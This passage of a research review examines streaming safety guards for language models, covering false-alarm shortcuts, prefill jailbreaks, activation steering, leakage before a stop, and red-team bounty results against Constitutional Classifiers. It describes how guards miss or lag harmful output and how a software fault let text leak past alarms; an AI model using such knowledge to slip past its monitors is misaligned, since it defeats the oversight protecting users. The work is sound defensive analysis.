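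Lenin and colleagues built 332 matched pairs for HaloGuard 2.0 that test directly for the shortcut. In each pair, one answer turns harmful partway through while the other stays safe to the end. A guard handles a pair correctly if it fires on the harmful answer and not on the safe one. The requests did not appear in the training data, and Lenin and colleagues finalized the test set before generating any of the corrective data.

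The base guard, trained on conventional data, got only 13.9 per cent of the pairs right. The table shows where it fired, with pair counts calculated from the published shares.

| Where the base guard fired | Share of pairs | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Only on the harmful answer | 13.9% | 46 |
| On both answers | 45.8% | 152 |
| On neither answer | 40.4% | 134 |
| Only on the safe answer | 0% | 0 |

Lenin and colleagues argue that a guard judging the answers would sometimes flag only the safe answer in a pair, and that a guard that never does so must be relying on the request, which both answers share. The absence of such errors is weak evidence by itself, since a very good guard would not make them either. The 152 pairs in which the guard flagged both answers are stronger evidence. It flagged 60 per cent of the harmful answers but also 46 per cent of the safe ones, so an alarm was a poor indication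 of whether an answer was harmful.

In the harmful answers, the median first alarm came 40 tokens before the harmful text began.

The twins also use similar vocabulary, so the guard might have been reacting to words in the answers as well as to the request. Results from an intermediate version of the guard make the request the likelier cause. That version raised 37.4 per cent of its false alarms within the first three tokens. At the first token, it scored the harmless answers it would later flag at 0.59 and other harmless answers at 0.24. One token of text can hardly explain such a difference.

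### Teaching a guard to wait

More harmless examples alone do not remove the shortcut. In one early experiment, Lenin and colleagues relabelled 19,033 borderline answers as safe without adding harmful answers to match. The false-alarm rate halved, but the share of harmful answers the guard caught fell by 17 percentage points, apparently because it had started classifying whole topics as safe.

They then built the second training set described earlier, a corrective set of 106,043 answers, about half of them harmful. Every safe answer is paired with a harmful one that responds to the same request with similar words and at similar length, so the guard can't use the request to tell the two apart. About half of the harmful answers begin with safe text, so the guard also has to learn to wait for the change from safe to harmful.

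The same language model must write both twins, or the guard may learn to tell them apart by style. In an early version of the corrective data, different models wrote the safe and harmful twins. A guard trained on it handled 88 per cent of the test pairs correctly, up from 13.9 per cent, but its average F1 score on six public benchmarks rose by only 0.16 points. Lenin and colleagues attribute part of this mismatch to style. A high score on matched pairs can therefore be misleading too, especially because the same process produced the test pairs and the corrective data.

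Corrective training made the guard better at judging the answer, but it also bunched the guard's scores together, so no single threshold separated safe from harmful answers as well as before. In an early round, the corrected guard's F1 score on the benchmarks was 69.1, below the base guard's 72.8. Lenin and colleagues therefore released a guard whose weights (internal parameters) are the average of the two guards' weights.

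The released guard reached an F1 score of 83.6 and raised 912 false alarms on the six benchmarks, compared with 1,465 false alarms for the base guard. These gains may be somewhat overstated because Lenin and colleagues designed the corrective data partly around the base guard's errors on the same benchmarks, although they screened out copies of the benchmark answers.

Averaging also undid part of the improvement in timing. In an earlier round, Lenin and colleagues compared the equal average with the corrective model alone:

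| | Equal average | Corrective model alone |
|---|---|---|
| Onset recall | 47.6% | 72.6% |
| Average F1 on six benchmarks | 81.0 | 76.3 |

Onset recall is apparently the share of harmful answers that the guard catches once the harm has begun. Compared with the average, the corrective model alone gained 25 points of onset recall and lost 4.7 points of F1. An operator choosing by benchmark scores would pick the average, even though it catches far fewer answers that turn harmful partway through. Lenin and colleagues suggest that operators who care most about early detection may prefer a model closer to the corrective one. They did not publish the same comparison for the final version, so the size of the trade-off may have changed.

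### When an early alarm is an error

*NExT-Guard* found early alarms in two other guards trained on labels for individual tokens, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream and the Streaming Content Monitor from Li and colleagues. On 300 answers in which people had marked where the harm began, both guards raised alarms near the start of the answer far more often than harm began there.

*NExT-Guard* attributes premature alarms to isolated keywords. In some of its examples, Qwen3Guard-Stream fired too early even when it received only the answer, so the request cannot have been the cause. The paper's own guard avoids token labels. It takes a model trained to judge finished text, breaks the model's activations down into many features, and tracks the 32 or so that best distinguish unsafe examples from safe ones. Its alarms were distributed much like the human-marked onsets of harm.

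This comparison is weaker evidence of premature alarms than the matched pairs are, because it compares overall distributions rather than the alarm and the onset in each answer. The annotators also marked only explicitly risky text, which places the onset late.

All 300 answers contain harmful text, so stopping any of them before that text appeared spared the reader from it. Whether an early alarm was a mistake depends on the other answers that could have followed the same opening. If nine in ten would have been harmful, stopping was reasonable. If only one in 20 would have been, the guard was right by chance this time, and stopping at that opening would usually have cut off a harmless answer.

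A tester could measure this with the method *ProbGuard* uses for its training targets. The chatbot would write, say, 20 new continuations from the point of each alarm, and a judge would count the harmful ones. This would distinguish well-founded forecasts from lucky guesses and reveal some of the false alarms that operators normally cannot check.

How much risk justifies a stop depends on the harm. Suppose letting the harmful text out is k times as bad as stopping a harmless answer. If the only choice is to stop now or release the whole answer, stopping is better when the risk exceeds

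1 ÷ (1 + k).

The limit is 50 per cent for a mild insult with k = 1 and 0.1 per cent for weapons instructions with k = 999.

A guard can usually wait for more text, and waiting does no harm while the next tokens are harmless. Ideally, it raises the alarm just before the first harmful token reaches the reader. A hold-back buffer makes this much easier, because a guard with a 40-token buffer can examine 40 tokens that it would otherwise have to predict. Forecasting is therefore most useful when a product cannot delay its text, or cannot delay it for as long as the guard needs.

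### Turning the answer around

Some defences try to change what the model writes next. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) addresses a weakness in safety training, which mostly teaches a model to refuse in its first few words. Once the model has begun a harmful answer, it tends to carry on. An attacker can exploit this with a prefill, harmful text inserted at the start of the model's own answer. With a 100-token prefill, even Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than a quarter of the time.

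Special tokens mark where the model's turn begins in a conversation, and the model has learned to decide there whether to refuse. Zhang and colleagues insert these tokens again in the middle of an answer. In the first version of their method, the system pauses at intervals, for example every 100 tokens, and adds the special tokens to a temporary copy of the conversation. The model then writes up to 20 more tokens in the copy. If this new text contains a refusal, the system stops the answer and shows the refusal. Otherwise, it discards the copy and continues the original answer.

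In the second version, the model writes no extra text. A probe examines the activations at the inserted tokens and stops the answer if they indicate harm. Each check takes about 25 milliseconds, however long the answer is.

Zhang and colleagues tested both versions on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, using 500-token harmful prefills from four collections of dangerous requests. The model alone refused to continue in at most 1.3 per cent of cases. The first version raised this to between 79.2 and 93.6 per cent, and the probe raised it to between 99.7 and 100 per cent. The first version refused 6.2 per cent of the harmless XSTest requests, and the probe refused 0.4 per cent.

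A refusal rate of almost 100 per cent after a 500-token prefill shows that the system recognises harm when 500 harmful tokens are already there, but not that little harmful text escapes. In a separate test with adversarial requests, Zhang and colleagues checked every 25 tokens and counted an attack as defeated if any check succeeded. If an answer is harmful from its first token and the product shows text immediately, 25 harmful tokens get out before the first check, or 100 if the checks are 100 tokens apart. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that "a few harmful tokens may be emitted before the cutoff".

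More frequent checks would help only up to a point. Zhang and colleagues found that, in a Llama model, the activations of harmful and harmless conversations overlapped at the start of the answer and became easier to separate as the answer got longer. The signal is therefore weakest at the start, when an alarm would prevent the most leakage.

### Edits that do not wait for an alarm

Any-Depth Alignment still depends on a check being triggered. *TRACE* (Garg, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that changes the model's activations during generation, without waiting for a risk score to reach a threshold.

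TRACE first learns a list of 800 recurring activation patterns, which Garg and colleagues call concepts. It then counts how often each concept occurs in harmful and harmless training answers. If a concept occurs in N answers, H of them harmful, and the overall share of harmful answers is r, its estimated risk is

p = (H + 10r) ÷ (N + 10).

The added terms pull the estimate towards the overall share when a concept is rare. For example, with r = 0.3, a concept that occurs in 40 answers, 30 of them harmful, has p = 33 ÷ 50 = 0.66. TRACE labels a concept harmful if p is higher than r, as it is here.

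For each harmful concept, TRACE finds the harmless concept with the most similar average activation. While the chatbot writes, TRACE matches each new token's activation to the nearest concept. If that concept is harmful, TRACE rotates the activation partway towards the harmless side without changing its length, rotating it further for riskier concepts. This changes the probabilities for the next token, so the chatbot might continue with a warning instead of the next harmful instruction.

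Garg and colleagues tested this on three models with about 8 billion parameters each, using two collections of requests, WildGuard and S-Eval. They measured attack success on requests that had originally received a harmful answer, and refusals on requests that had originally received a safe one.

| Model and requests | Attack success, before → after | Refusals on safe cases, before → after |
|---|---|---|
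| Qwen3, WildGuard | 87.3% → 30.6% | 24.8% → 25.4% |
| Qwen3, S-Eval | 63.4% → 6.2% | 55.7% → 55.5% |
| Llama 3.1, WildGuard | 85.4% → 59.2% | 30.7% → 31.3% |
| Llama 3.1, S-Eval | 76.6% → 11.0% | 84.8% → 85.6% |
| InternLM3, WildGuard | 84.1% → 43.5% | 23.3% → 23.4% |
| InternLM3, S-Eval | 79.5% → 24.9% | 50.2% → 51.4% |

TRACE's main advantage is that it hardly changed how often the models refused safe cases. A simpler method, which pushes every activation towards refusal, reduced attack success to zero but made the models refuse at least 92.7 per cent of the safe cases. TRACE's protection is much less complete, especially on WildGuard, where the Llama model still produced a harmful answer more than half the time. The safe answers may also have become worse, even though refusal rates were stable. In three of the six settings, the edited text failed one of the four quality limits Garg and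 colleagues set, which covered problems such as repetition.

The attack success rate measures whether the answer as a whole is harmful, not how much harmful text appeared in answers that TRACE redirected. If TRACE detects a harmful concept in a neutral opening, it may prevent the harmful text altogether. If the concept first appears with the harmful text, the chatbot has already generated the first harmful token by the time the edit takes effect, so the edit can influence only later tokens.

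Like a stop, an edit cannot take back text that has reached the reader. If an answer gives two steps of a procedure and then turns into a refusal, the reader still has both steps. The released text also stays in the prefix, so it continues to influence the model and may lead it to produce harmful text again.

Redirection also makes leakage harder to measure. An answer may turn harmful, recover and turn harmful again, so the distance from the onset to the last released token would include harmless text. A tester would have to mark each harmful passage and add up the tokens released from all of them.

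A hold-back buffer would let a system delete harmful text as well as steer the rest of the answer. If the harmful tokens are all still in the buffer when the guard fires, the system can delete them, return to the last harmless sentence and let the model continue from there with its activations edited. The reader would notice only a short pause. If the start of the harmful text has already left the buffer, the system can delete only the part the reader has not yet received.

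## How far leakage limits the value of stopping an answer midway

Buffers, forecasts and mid-answer edits can all reduce leakage, but none of them affects text that the reader already has. The argument that leakage limits mid-stream defences has three premises:

1. Nobody can recall text after the product has released it.
2. At any false-alarm rate that users will tolerate, a guard needs some harmful tokens before it can fire.
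3. Those tokens can do harm.

If all three are true, a defence that only reacts to harmful text will let some harm through, and changing its threshold cannot prevent this.

### Released text and generated text

Anyone can save a stream as it arrives, but the operator can still delete whatever is in a hold-back buffer.

For their video test, Cao and colleagues calculated the results of a perfect detector that halts every stream at its first harmful chunk. Viewers would see no harmful frames, but the detector would also interrupt 3.1 per cent of the harmless streams, presumably because the labelling software had marked some of their frames as harmful. A product can therefore show an answer in pieces without leakage if it checks each piece correctly before releasing it.

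A guard that checks each token before release can still leak harmful text if the evidence of harm comes later. The guard from Wei and colleagues works this way. It added only 2.33 milliseconds per token, which lengthened a 1,024-token answer from 19.32 to 21.71 seconds. In the case of the ten taunts, it still released 104 tokens because each had passed its own check. To block earlier tokens using later evidence, the product has to hold them for longer than their own check takes.

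Lenin and colleagues recommend a short buffer for operators who cannot accept any leakage under their most severe policies. A buffer helps most when a few words cause all the harm, but severe policies cover only some harm of this kind. For example, HaloGuard 2.0 treats a rude answer as safe if it gives no help with anything dangerous, so a buffer used with this guard would not stop the user from seeing a slur in such an answer.

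The first premise therefore stands, but it applies only to harmful text that leaves the buffer before the stop.

### Alarms before the harm begins

The obvious objection to the second premise is that forecasting guards sometimes fire before any harmful text exists. The downside of firing that early depends on how many harmless answers begin the same way as harmful ones.

Suppose 100 answers to the same request share their first 30 words, and two of them then turn harmful. At word 30, a guard cannot distinguish those two from the other 98, so it must stop all 100 or none. A probe has no advantage, since the same request and opening produce the same activations. Stopping early is easier to justify if most of the 100 would turn harmful.

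Most of the early alarms that researchers have examined did not predict harm well. HaloGuard's base version often fired before the harm began, but it also fired on many of the matching harmless answers. *FreoStream* reports that guards without access to future text protect less well against deliberate attacks, which is when an operator most needs an early alarm.

The second premise is therefore too broad. A guard can stop an answer before harmful text begins if the request and the opening already make harm likely. But if many harmless answers share that opening, the guard has to wait for harmful tokens, and the delay bound then sets a minimum on the average wait.

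### Three shapes of harm

Whether a few leaked tokens matter depends on how the harm grows as more of the answer gets out. Let H(x) be the share of the full harm done once x of 200 harmful tokens have reached the reader. Three simple shapes cover much of the range:

- **All at once:** H(x) = 1 from the first token. A slur comes close to this, as does the "Yes" that confirms a woman's address to a stalker.
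- **Proportional:** H(x) = x ÷ 200. A long passage of abuse or a list of separate taunts is roughly like this.
- **Only when nearly complete:** H(x) = 0 below 180 tokens and 1 from there on. A procedure that fails if any step is missing has this shape.

The table shows the share of harm prevented by stopping an answer midway. The last two columns assume that the guard misses 16 per cent of harmful answers, which is close to ToRA's miss rate at its looser setting, and stops the rest after 10 harmful tokens.

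| Shape of harm | Stop after 10 tokens | Stop after 100 tokens | Stop after 10, with misses | The same with a 20-token buffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 0% | 0% | 0% | 84% |
| Proportional | 95% | 50% | 80% | 84% |
| Only when nearly complete | 100% | 100% | 84% | 84% |

The buffer prevents far more of the harm that happens all at once, four percentage points more of the proportional harm, and no more of the harm from the procedure. With the buffer, how harm builds up over an answer no longer matters, and all the remaining harm comes from answers the guard misses. An operator worried only about long procedures would gain more from a lower miss rate than from a faster guard.

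Many answers contain one decisive fact at an unpredictable point. If an address is equally likely to appear anywhere in a 200-token answer, it has a 5 per cent chance of starting within the first 10 tokens. Averaged over many such answers, the harm is roughly proportional to the number of tokens released, although in any single answer it happens all at once.

How much harm a partial answer can do also depends on what the reader already knows. A procedure may be useless to a beginner until it is complete, but someone who knows every step except one needs only that step. The third premise is therefore true for some kinds of harm and some readers, but largely false for a beginner who needs a long procedure.

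Sharma and colleagues use a model of this last case to estimate what their safeguards achieve. A process has N steps, and all of them must succeed. A non-expert completes a step 95 per cent of the time with a fully detailed answer, 50 per cent of the time with half the detail, and 5 per cent of the time with less. Without safeguards, every answer is fully detailed. With safeguards, they assume that 60 per cent of the answers are fully detailed and 40 per cent have half the detail, which is roughly what their most successful attacker achieved. The average chance of completing a step is then

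0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77.

The chance of success in a five-step process falls from 77 to 27 per cent. In a 50-step process, it falls from 7.7 per cent to about two in a million, a factor of about 36,000. Sharma and colleagues report a factor of about 100,000, based on the median of simulated processes.

Sharma and colleagues present the model as an illustration, and its result depends heavily on the assumption that a failed step ends the attempt. If the person instead notices each failure and gets a second try with the same chance of success, the chance of completing 50 steps is about 88 per cent without safeguards and 6.6 per cent with them. The safeguards then reduce the chance by a factor of only about 13. They acknowledge that non-experts could probably recover from some errors.

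### The 2025 test of Constitutional Classifiers

Sharma and colleagues ran the best-known test of a mid-stream defence against determined people, using a prototype of Constitutional Classifiers. The prototype guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet with one classifier for requests and another for answers. Anthropic recruited the attackers through HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay outsiders to report security faults. Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 actively took part. Sharma and colleagues estimated the total effort from usage logs and the participants' own reports at 4,720 hours, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. The abstract gives the cautious figure of over 3,000.

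Participants tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on nearly all questions in a field. It paid $95,000 in total for partial successes and surveys.

To grade the answers, Sharma and colleagues had a model without safety training answer each question and turned its answers into a rubric of key information. A language model then measured how much of this information each submitted answer contained. An answer counted as a success if it scored at least half the average for unguarded answers.

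None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions, though nine succeeded on more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required the full detail of an unguarded answer, no report succeeded on more than five. By that stricter standard, the best participant succeeded on six questions across all their reports combined.

Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, was disappointed that the goal was a single universal jailbreak. He argued that a method that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap. The disagreement is partly about how many answers an attacker needs to cause harm. Requiring success on all ten questions makes sense if an attacker needs nearly every step of a process. If one answer is enough, the result for each question matters more. The easiest question was jailbroken in more than 30 reports and the hardest in four.

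The scores could be too high or too low. Sharma and colleagues believe that many high-scoring answers were much less useful than their scores suggest, because long answers collected points simply by being long. But participants earned their reward once an answer had half the detail, so they had little reason to push for more.

The prototype also refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic, far too much for a real product. Sharma and colleagues then trained an improved version on a narrower subject, chemical weapons. It raised the refusal rate on 5,000 ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, and required 23.7 per cent more computation. In automated tests, it cut the success rate of attacks from 86 per cent to less than 5 per cent. The bounty participants never attacked this version, so the evidence that people struggled to break the system and the evidence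 that ordinary users could tolerate it come from different versions.

### The 128 tokens after the alarm

The software fault mentioned earlier, which released up to 128 tokens after the classifier raised an alarm, made one report in this test look like a universal jailbreak.

In English, 128 tokens are nearly 100 words. If the guard in the earlier example fired after 10 harmful tokens and the software let out another 128, 138 of the 200 would leak. If harm is proportional to the number of tokens leaked, the share that the stop prevents would fall from 95 to 31 per cent. But the stop would still prevent all the harm from a procedure that is useless until 180 tokens are out.

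Some of the weapons questions in the test evidently weren't like that procedure, at least under the grading rule, because the leaked text looked like a complete success. Some answers may have been so short that 128 tokens covered most of what was left, or their important details may have come early.

Retraining the classifier or changing its threshold would not have fixed this fault. A test that replays stored answers through the classifier would have missed it and counted each answer as caught. The fault was discovered because people attacked the assembled product and Anthropic graded the text they obtained. Sharma and colleagues conclude that outsiders should attack the deployment software as well as the classifiers.

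### How often the stop came too late

Sharma and colleagues also checked directly whether their improved system stopped answers soon enough. They took 10,000 answers a model had written in response to attacks, and the system blocked 96.70 per cent of the attempts. When the answer classifier triggered the block, they cut the answer off at the token where the classifier's score first exceeded the threshold. They then used a language model to judge whether the text before the cut was harmful, by comparing it with an unguarded answer to the same question. It classed 117 fragments as harmful, or 1.17 per cent of all attempts.

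This test measures whether the released text was harmful, which a token count does not. But the figure of 1.17 per cent probably understates how often the answers stopped midway leaked harmful text, because the 10,000 attempts include those that the request classifier blocked, which cannot leak anything. If the answer classifier had stopped 2,000 answers, for example, 5.9 per cent of them would have leaked harmful text.

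The judge may also have passed fragments that contained one useful detail, since it compared each fragment with a full answer. The simulation assumes that the stream ends at the alarm, but the software in the bounty test did not end it there.

About 330 attempts got past both classifiers, nearly three times the number the system stopped too late. Some of those answers may have been harmless, but the result fits the published tests of other text guards, where misses also outnumber late alarms.

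### What Anthropic has reported since

Anthropic opened a public version of the test soon after the paper. It ran from 3 to 10 February 2025, according to The Decoder (2025), and had eight questions, according to Willison. Anthropic's later summary, *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, reports that a bounty programme for the first generation of classifiers turned up one universal jailbreak. The jailbreak was presumably found after the 405-person test, since the paper on that test reports none.

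Anthropic ran another invitation-only programme that spring. On 22 May, its participants moved to a new programme that tested the classifiers on a newer model, Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic, *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, 2025).

Cunningham and colleagues report that further testing of their version of the original design found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that obtained at least half the detail on more than five of eight questions. Four of the 13 succeeded on all eight questions. The attackers reported that these four took an average of 27 hours each to find.

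The production system that Cunningham and colleagues describe did better. In about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours, attackers found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work, and no universal jailbreak. At the older system's rate, we would expect about 3.7 vulnerabilities in that many attempts. The result is encouraging but not conclusive, because even without any real improvement, attackers would have about a 12 per cent chance of finding one or none if the attempts were independent.

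Participants in the bounty programme found no universal jailbreak for an intermediate version either, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

### What other layers add

A check on requests reduces leakage by preventing harmful answers from starting. Sharma and colleagues measured the effect on a random tenth of the prompts from the bounty test, adding one layer at a time:

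| Defence | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Model without safety training | About 16% |
| Model trained to refuse | About 14% |
| Trained model and request classifier | 2% |
| Trained model, request classifier and answer classifier | 0.5% |

Of 1,000 such prompts, about 140 would get a harmful answer from the trained model alone. The request classifier reduces this to 20, and the answer classifier stops 15 of those. Only those 15 can leak part of their text, while the remaining five get out in full. Without the request classifier, up to 140 harmful answers would reach the answer classifier, and each could leak some text before it was stopped.

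These figures come with two qualifications. Even the model without safety training gave harmful answers to only 16 per cent of the prompts, probably because participants had often changed the meaning of the questions. The prototype's classifiers were also unusually strict, so a request classifier that ordinary users would tolerate might have blocked fewer attacks.

Refusal training seems to add little here because the prompts came from people who were trying to defeat the safeguards. It does more against someone who simply asks a harmful question, since a model that refuses from the first word produces no harmful text to leak.

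Two guards protect less than their separate scores suggest if they tend to miss the same harmful exchanges. HaloGuard 1.0, which checks requests, misses 9.5 per cent of harmful requests on public tests, and HaloGuard 2.0 misses 19.5 per cent of harmful answers. If these errors were independent, fewer than 2 per cent of harmful exchanges would get past both. But the same written policies shaped the training data for both guards, so both could miss harmful exchanges on subjects that the policies describe poorly.

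Lenin and colleagues plan a joint test of the two guards. They already attack the combined system every week and record which guard should have stopped each successful attack. A joint test would also have to count false alarms. At the published false-alarm rates of 4.3 per cent for requests and 14.3 per cent for answers, the two guards together would interrupt about 18 per cent of harmless exchanges if those errors were independent. The test sets contain many sensitive subjects, so the share would be lower in ordinary use.

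A request filter is weakest when the request reveals little about what it seeks. Every unsafe request in the main video test named what it asked for, which makes such requests relatively easy to filter. Cao and colleagues therefore describe their guard as a complement to a request filter rather than a replacement for it.

Small leaks can add up over many requests, and a guard that scores one answer at a time does not measure the total. Operators can respond by reviewing accounts as well as answers. A stated aim of Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* is to test the company's monitoring systems. Sharma and colleagues recommend monitoring for new kinds of attack and responding quickly, so that a successful method soon stops working.

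Human review is practical only if the guard raises few false alarms. At the production system's rate of 0.05 per cent, a million exchanges produce 500 flags, which take about 42 hours to review at five minutes each. At 0.38 per cent, the same traffic would produce 3,800 flags and take more than 300 hours. Review also requires the company to keep and read some private conversations. Because it takes place after the text has reached the user, it can prevent only later leaks from the same account.

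### What a late stop still achieves

If the first few words do all the harm, stopping the answer later prevents only what would have come next, such as a second slur or more details about the same person. This mainly helps readers who didn't want the text.

For a long procedure, stopping the answer after 10 of 200 tokens prevents nearly all the harm expected from a beginner. It may also push attackers towards methods that make the answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions, using two attacks of the kind that had worked against the older classifiers. The model answered 74.2 per cent correctly without an attack, but only 32.3 per cent with one attack and 49 per cent with the other. A beginner who cannot tell right answers from wrong ones would struggle to use such a model for a process with many steps. But the two attacks reduced accuracy by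 different amounts, and attackers may find others that reduce it less.

Unlike a missed answer, a late alarm also shows the operator which conversation triggered the guard and at what point. This can help the operator block similar requests before the model starts to answer. If the alarm came too late to keep someone's address off the screen, a reviewer can still suspend the requester's account and, where the law and the service's rules allow, warn the person who lives there.
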